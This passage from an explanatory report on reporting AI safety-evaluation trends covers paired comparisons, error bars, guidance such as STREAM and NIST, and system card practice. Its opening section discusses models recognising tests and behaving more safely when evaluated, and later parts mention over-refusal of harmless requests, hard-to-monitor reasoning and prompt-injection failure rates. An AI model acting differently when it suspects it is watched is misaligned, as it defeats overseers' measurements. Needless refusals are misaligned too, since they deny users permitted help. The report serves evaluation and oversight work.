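Nearly all of the improvement disappears on the realistic version. The two changes differ by 2.9 points with a standard error of 1.4 (treating the four results as independent), so the difference is barely significant. The standard error is large because it combines the noise of four scores, which is why a test for recognition needs more prompts than an ordinary comparison.

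This pattern may also have arisen because the developer trained the new model on prompts that resemble the standard test, so that it learned safe answers to those prompts and little else. Fresh prompts in the same artificial style can help distinguish the two causes. If the new model does well only on the old prompts, it has probably memorized them. If it also does well on the fresh ones, the tester can randomly add or remove a single clue, such as an obviously fake company name. A change in the violation rate would then be direct evidence that the clue affects behavior.

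Testers can also count how often the model's written reasoning mentions being tested. This takes little work, but the count probably underestimates recognition, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. If violation rates differ between responses with and without such mentions, recognition may not be the cause, since the prompts that look most like tests may also be the easiest to refuse.

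Real conversations give a model the fewest clues that it is being tested. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI took anonymized conversations between users and GPT-5.2, had the new model rewrite the last response in each, and graded the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100 responses. If a model's score on a standard test improves sharply while its estimated violation rate in such conversations stays flat, one plausible explanation is that the model recognizes the test. The method needs a very large sample to detect changes in rare violations, and it can't easily cover agent tasks, because each action the model takes changes what happens next.

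## What a published trend should show

A developer can put nearly everything a reader needs to judge a change in safety scores into one table and a few sentences. The example table below uses invented numbers and assumes the developer ran its old and new models five times each on the same prompts.

| Category | Items | Old model, 5 runs | New model, 5 runs | Change in points (95% interval) | Tolerable rise | Items excluded | Test / judge version |
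|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 1,000 | 310 of 5,000 (6.2%) | 215 of 5,000 (4.3%) | -1.9 (-2.9 to -0.9) | 1.0 | 10 | 4 / 2 |
| Harassment | 1,000 | 150 of 5,000 (3.0%) | 155 of 5,000 (3.1%) | +0.1 (-0.7 to +0.9) | 1.0 | 0 | 4 / 2 |
| Self-harm | 600 | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 63 of 3,000 (2.1%) | +0.1 (-0.7 to +0.9) | 0.5 | 0 | 4 / 3 |
| Weapons | 800 | 12 of 4,000 (0.3%) | 20 of 4,000 (0.5%) | +0.2 (-0.1 to +0.5) | 0.1 | 0 | 4 / 2 |
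| Unjustified refusals | 1,000 | 200 of 5,000 (4.0%) | 275 of 5,000 (5.5%) | +1.5 (+0.6 to +2.4) | 1.0 | 0 | 4 / 2 |

The developer would add two notes:

- Fraud: we removed ten prompts with missing text from both models' results. With them, the change is -1.8 points.
- Self-harm: we replaced judge version 2 with version 3 and regraded the old model's stored responses. We first published that model's rate as 1.6%, and it is now 2.0%.

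For each interval, the developer averaged the five answers to each item and then compared the models item by item. The developer fixed the tolerable rise (the non-inferiority margin) before running the tests. If some prompts shared a template, the developer would also need to include the number of template families in the table.

Without the second note, a reader might compare the new model's 2.1% on self-harm with the published 1.6% and see a rise of half a percentage point. Most of that rise comes from the new judge.

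### Rewriting the headline

A developer could summarize these results as "The new model is our safest yet, with violations down 15% and no significant regression in any safety category." The figures are correct. Violations in the four safety categories fell from 532 to 453, and the overall fall of 0.5 points is statistically significant (95% interval 0.1 to 0.9).

The sentence is still misleading. Fraud accounts for the whole improvement, and violations in the other three categories rose from 222 to 238. "No significant regression" also obscures a difference between harassment and self-harm. Their rows show the same change and interval, but the developer can rule out an intolerable rise only for harassment, where its limit was higher. The sentence also omits the rise in unjustified refusals, which may explain some of the fall in fraud violations.

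A fairer version would be:

> The new model broke the fraud policy less often than the old one (4.3% of responses, down from 6.2%), but it refused more harmless requests (5.5%, up from 4.0%). Harassment violations did not rise by more than our limit of one percentage point. We cannot yet rule out that self-harm or weapons violations rose by more than our limits.

Journalists and busy officials want one number, and if the developer doesn't supply one, somebody else will. The developer can offer "violations fell by 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9), all in fraud". This is as short as the misleading version, and a reader who remembers only this much won't think the model improved everywhere.

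The weapons row shows that a sensible limit can be impossible to check with a benchmark alone. With the scatter in this example, the developer would need about 16,000 weapons prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 0.1 points, even if the models were equally safe. Few developers could write that many good prompts. Having experts read all 32 violating responses, without knowing which model wrote each one, is a better use of time.

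Reruns are expensive too. Five runs of both models on this test produce 44,000 responses, and a long agent task costs far more than a single answer. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), advises testers to balance statistical power against their budget when choosing the number of items and trials. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

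The invented intervals assume that half the variance in single answers comes from reruns. On that assumption, running each model only once would widen the intervals by about 60%. The fall in fraud would still be significant, but the rise in unjustified refusals would be borderline. A developer can also save half the cost by reusing the old model's stored responses if the prompts and harness have not changed.

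### When significance becomes a pass mark

If a developer promises to release only models with "no significant regression", the easiest way to keep the promise is to test them on few prompts. In the earlier example of a real rise from 3% to 4%, an ordinary two-sided test with 1,000 prompts missed the rise 39% of the time. With 250 prompts, the test would miss it 80% of the time.

Requiring the developer to rule out a rise larger than the tolerable one reverses this incentive. A small test gives a wide interval, which makes such a rise harder to rule out, so the developer has a good reason to test more.

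The limit is still a pass mark, so a developer could set it generously or repeat the test until one run passes. Fixing the limit and the number of runs in advance makes both harder. The developer should also publish the interval itself. With a limit of 1.0, an upper end of 0.98 deserves almost as much concern as one of 1.02, but readers who see only "passed" and "failed" would treat the two results as opposites.

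### Drawing the trend

A chart usually reaches more people than the table behind it, and small drawing choices can create or hide a trend. These conventions prevent the most common mistakes:

- **Show individual results.** Draw each daily score as a faint point behind the rolling average. Otherwise one bad day can look like a week of mildly bad results.
- **State the window length.** Write "7-day average" or "30-day average" next to the line. The longer average lags further behind, so a reader who doesn't know the window will misjudge when a fall began.
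- **Break the line where the test changed.** A continuous line makes a jump caused by a new judge look like a change in the model. If the developer made bridge runs, it can plot those models' scores on both sides of the break.
- **Give each release its own baseline.** Restart the average and redraw the reference line when the model changes. Otherwise the first weeks of a new release contain results from the old one.
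- **Keep the axes fixed.** Use the same range in every report, starting at zero violations.
- **Leave changes within noise uncoloured.** Red and green tell readers that something happened, even when chance is a good explanation.

The axis range matters most when scores are close to perfect. In the model table, the share of safe responses in the four safety categories rises from 96.9% to 97.3%. On an axis from 96.5% to 97.5%, the new model's bar is about twice as tall as the old one's, while on an axis from 0% to 100% the two bars look almost the same. A chart of violation rates that starts at zero shows the fall at its proper size, with the new bar 15% shorter.

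Google DeepMind coloured even a 0.02% change in its Gemini 3.1 Pro model card. In the model table, only fraud (green) and unjustified refusals (red) would be coloured.

Grey markers for the other three rows would be a smaller problem, since readers may take grey to mean "unchanged". The developer could use a solid grey marker for harassment, where it has ruled out an intolerable rise, and hollow ones for self-harm and weapons, where it has not.

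A note at the front of a report can explain conventions that apply to every chart. The UK AI Security Institute uses one in its trends report to explain that step lines follow the best model so far and error bars show standard errors. It adds that the bars appear "where applicable", so readers have to guess why some charts lack them.

### What an error bar covers

Many charts have unlabeled error bars, which can change the conclusion readers draw. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, argues that most AI developers who draw error bars extend them one standard error on each side. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of covering the true value, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does, so they see a clear winner whenever two bars don't touch.

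In the earlier 1,000-prompt example, the old model had 30 violations and the new one had 42. One-standard-error bars run from 2.5% to 3.5% for the old model and from 3.6% to 4.8% for the new one. The bars don't overlap, yet the unpaired p-value is 0.15. When two models have the same true rate and equal standard errors, their one-standard-error bars will not overlap in about 16 of every 100 comparisons.

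Arawjo recommends clearly labeled 95% confidence intervals. Readers who take overlapping intervals to mean no difference will miss some real differences, but he considers the extra caution reasonable because AI tests are imperfect measures anyway. That argument suits a claim that a new model is better, but it works less well for a safety regression, where too much caution about declaring a difference means missing the harm.

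His survey of current practice found error bars that were unclear in several ways. Scale AI reports scores plus or minus a number, which its full leaderboard calls only a "range". Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels its bars as standard errors in only two views of its data. METR labels its 95% intervals clearly but draws them so faintly that they are easy to miss.

Anthropic labels some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that this leaves unclear whether the bar is a standard error or an interval. If Anthropic resampled only the repeated attempts at each problem, the bars would also leave out variation from the choice of problems and cover only rerun noise. A good label therefore also states which claim the bar supports, a distinction that NIST asks evaluators to make. An example is "95% interval for the change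 on prompts like these, five runs per model".

#### Gradient plots

Even a well-labelled error bar has a hard edge, and readers treat values just inside it very differently from values just outside. Arawjo cites *Error Bars Considered Harmful*, in which Correll and Gleicher (2014) found this all-or-nothing reading in experiments with viewers of bar charts. Viewers also judged values inside the coloured bar to be more likely than values the same distance above its top.

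Correll and Gleicher's alternative is the gradient plot, which shows the 95% interval as a solid block of colour and fades out beyond its ends. People drew more accurate conclusions from gradient plots than from ordinary error bars. Violin plots, whose width shows how plausible each value is, worked equally well.

The original fade is calculated from a bell curve, which often isn't justified for small AI tests. Arawjo proposes a simpler version, which he calls a smudge plot. The tester computes 95%, 99% and 99.9% intervals by whatever method suits the data, draws the 95% interval in solid colour, and fades the colour to 20% opacity at the edge of the 99% interval and 2% at the edge of the 99.9% interval.

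For the 1,000-prompt example, a smudge plot of the change would be solid from -0.2 to +2.6 points, fade to 20% at -0.6 and +3.0, and almost vanish at -1.1 and +3.5. Zero would lie near the lower end of the solid part, showing that a rise is more likely than a fall but far from certain.

The smudge should show the paired change, as it does here, rather than each model's score separately. Arawjo reports no reader tests of his version, so the evidence for it comes from similar designs. A labelled 95% interval is the safer choice for a developer that wants a familiar format, and it needs no special software.

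### What existing guidance asks for

Miller still gives the most detailed advice on comparing two models, which is to publish the paired difference with its standard error, interval and correlation. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of his paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' scores on popular tests, so the paired calculation is usually worthwhile. His advice covers the statistics of a comparison but not exclusions or changes of judge.

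The most detailed checklist is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025). Under STREAM, developers should report the number of items, the exact model version, the safety measures active during the test, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. They should also state what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this beforehand.

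The STREAM checklist has no item for the change since the previous model. A developer could satisfy every item in two successive reports and still leave readers unable to compare the results, for example by changing the judge between reports. The model table's paired change and version columns would provide the missing information.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, ISED, the Canadian government department for innovation and industry, proposes reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives an interval from 74% to 89%, matching the Wilson formula.

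ISED then compares that model with another that scores 87 and suggests that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to prefer either. The conclusion is right for these numbers, because even if the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly plus four more, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.125. But overlap is a poor general rule to include in official guidance.

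NIST released the first public draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyze and report results, and compliance is voluntary. NIST asked readers which practices were already established and which were still emerging, suggesting that it did not consider the advice settled.

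NIST has noted that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. For its AITE evaluation programme, NIST (2026) plans to show a measure of uncertainty with each model's scores.

In its July 2026 guidance, which builds on the NIST draft, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says testers should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders when they compare models or dates. The prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do. This makes sense for a test of dangerous knowledge, where a badly chosen prompt could hide an ability. But for an ordinary violation rate, different prompts would make a change in the rate almost impossible to interpret.

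| Guidance | Uncertainty | Change since the previous model | Sensitive details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Miller's advice) | Standard errors, clustered where items are related | Paired difference, interval and correlation | Not discussed |
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | A measure of uncertainty and the number of runs | Not on the checklist | A third party checks them and vouches for the report |
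| ISED | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations | Judged by overlapping intervals | Different detail for the public, trusted bodies and developers |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Enough items and trials for the budget | Same graders, rubrics and scoring criteria | Private questions or answers |

The guidance has a large gap in the area where developers publish most trends. STREAM covers tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes refusal tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. Neither document covers tables of violation rates, such as the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

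Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep test items secret. A published list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, and a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models. But publishing the number of prompts, the number of violations and the overlap between two models would not help attackers, so the need for secrecy doesn't justify leaving them out.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show the details that do need protection to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report. ISED also suggests that such bodies hold back part of a benchmark. If a model does much better on the public part than on the part it cannot have seen, memorization is a likely cause.

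### What recent system cards report

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. On their best-documented benchmarks, OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. All three graders had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

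The counts leave out differences that matter for trends. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals on a virology test, but the other two companies did not for their versions of it. Anthropic had published Miller's advice only six months before.

The virology test also shows why the table should include the test version. In OpenAI's report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which looked like no change. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct option per question. When SecureBio, the organization behind the test, later had both models identify every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been too close to its ceiling to show the improvement. A confidence interval around the 59% scores would not have revealed this problem with the format.

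OpenAI's newest major card, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has better statistics in places. Its table for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts includes 95% confidence intervals, and the text identifies them as such. The table below compares this with other examples from the three developers. The Anthropic example is from May 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed over time, so it is not a fair basis for judging Anthropic's current cards.

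| Practice | Good example | Weak example |
|---|---|---|
| Item counts | 5,000 health conversations (GPT-5.4); 33 questions on biological weapons (Claude Opus 4) | No counts for difficult conversations (GPT-5.4) or automated safety tests (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Intervals | Labelled 95% intervals on fixed jailbreak prompts (GPT-6 Astra) | No intervals on changes in health scores (GPT-5.4) or safety scores (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
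| Reruns | Jailbreak resistance plotted against the number of attempts (GPT-6 Astra) | A warning of "some variation" in results, without its size (GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra) |
| Significance claims | Claims about both gains and losses (GPT-5.4) | No test or p-value given with the claims (GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra) |
| Restated baselines | A warning that older models' values may come from later versions (GPT-5.4, GPT-6 Astra) | One GPT-5.2 violation rate went from 7.7% to 0.7% between cards |
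| Corrections | A dated change log (GPT-6 Astra) | The log entry for corrected health scores omits the old values (GPT-6 Astra) |

The number of questions is useful even when the developer gives no confidence interval, because readers can use it to estimate one. Anthropic's biological weapons test has 33 questions, so a score near 50% has a 95% interval of about 17 percentage points on each side. With so few questions, a small improvement by a later model could not be distinguished from chance.

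A published trend should also include the count that determines its precision. In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. The precision of that comparison depends mainly on the number of flags, which the overview doesn't give. A fall from 20 flags to 10 would have a p-value of about 0.10, while a fall from 200 to 100 would be very strong evidence of a difference.

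OpenAI also writes that Astra performed "on par with or better than" GPT-5.6 Sol across all safety evaluations. In the section on image inputs, it reports a regression on hate and calls it "not statistically significant". As in the GPT-5.4 card, "on par" seems to include any decline that isn't statistically significant.

Some of the card's disclosures are better than its wording. OpenAI puts bad news in the overview, where it says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When it updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix, so readers have a bridge run between the old and new versions.

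It handled the prompt injection tests less well. OpenAI has retired the connector test because recent models saturate it, but GPT-5.5 had failed on 3.7% of those attacks in April, so a final result for Astra would have been useful. On the replacement test for indirect attacks, the defence success rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

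### A report from a single run

A developer that can afford only one run of each model can still give readers most of this information. At a minimum, it should publish:

1. The number of items, each model's violations and the number of violations they share.
2. The paired change with its 95% interval.
3. The versions of the models, test and judge, and whether the old model's responses are new or stored.
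4. Any exclusions, with the result if they are put back.
5. The number of runs it made, including any it did not publish.

For the 1,000-prompt example, this takes three sentences:

> The old model broke the policy on 30 of 1,000 prompts and the new one on 42. Both broke it on 12 of the same prompts. The change is +1.2 points (95% interval -0.2 to +2.6), so we cannot rule out a rise of up to 2.6 points. We ran each model once on version 4 of the test with judge version 2, and excluded nothing.

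The interval is valid with a single run because the differences between the models' answers already include rerun noise. More runs would make it narrower. The fifth item on the list matters most here, because without it a reader cannot tell whether the result came from one planned run or was the best of ten.

If the developer kept the old model's total but not its individual results, it cannot make the paired comparison. It can still report the unpaired interval, from -0.4 to +2.8 points, if the test and judge are unchanged. If either has changed and the old model is no longer available, the developer should publish the new model's rate by itself, 4.2% with a Wilson interval from 3.1% to 5.6%, and start a new series.
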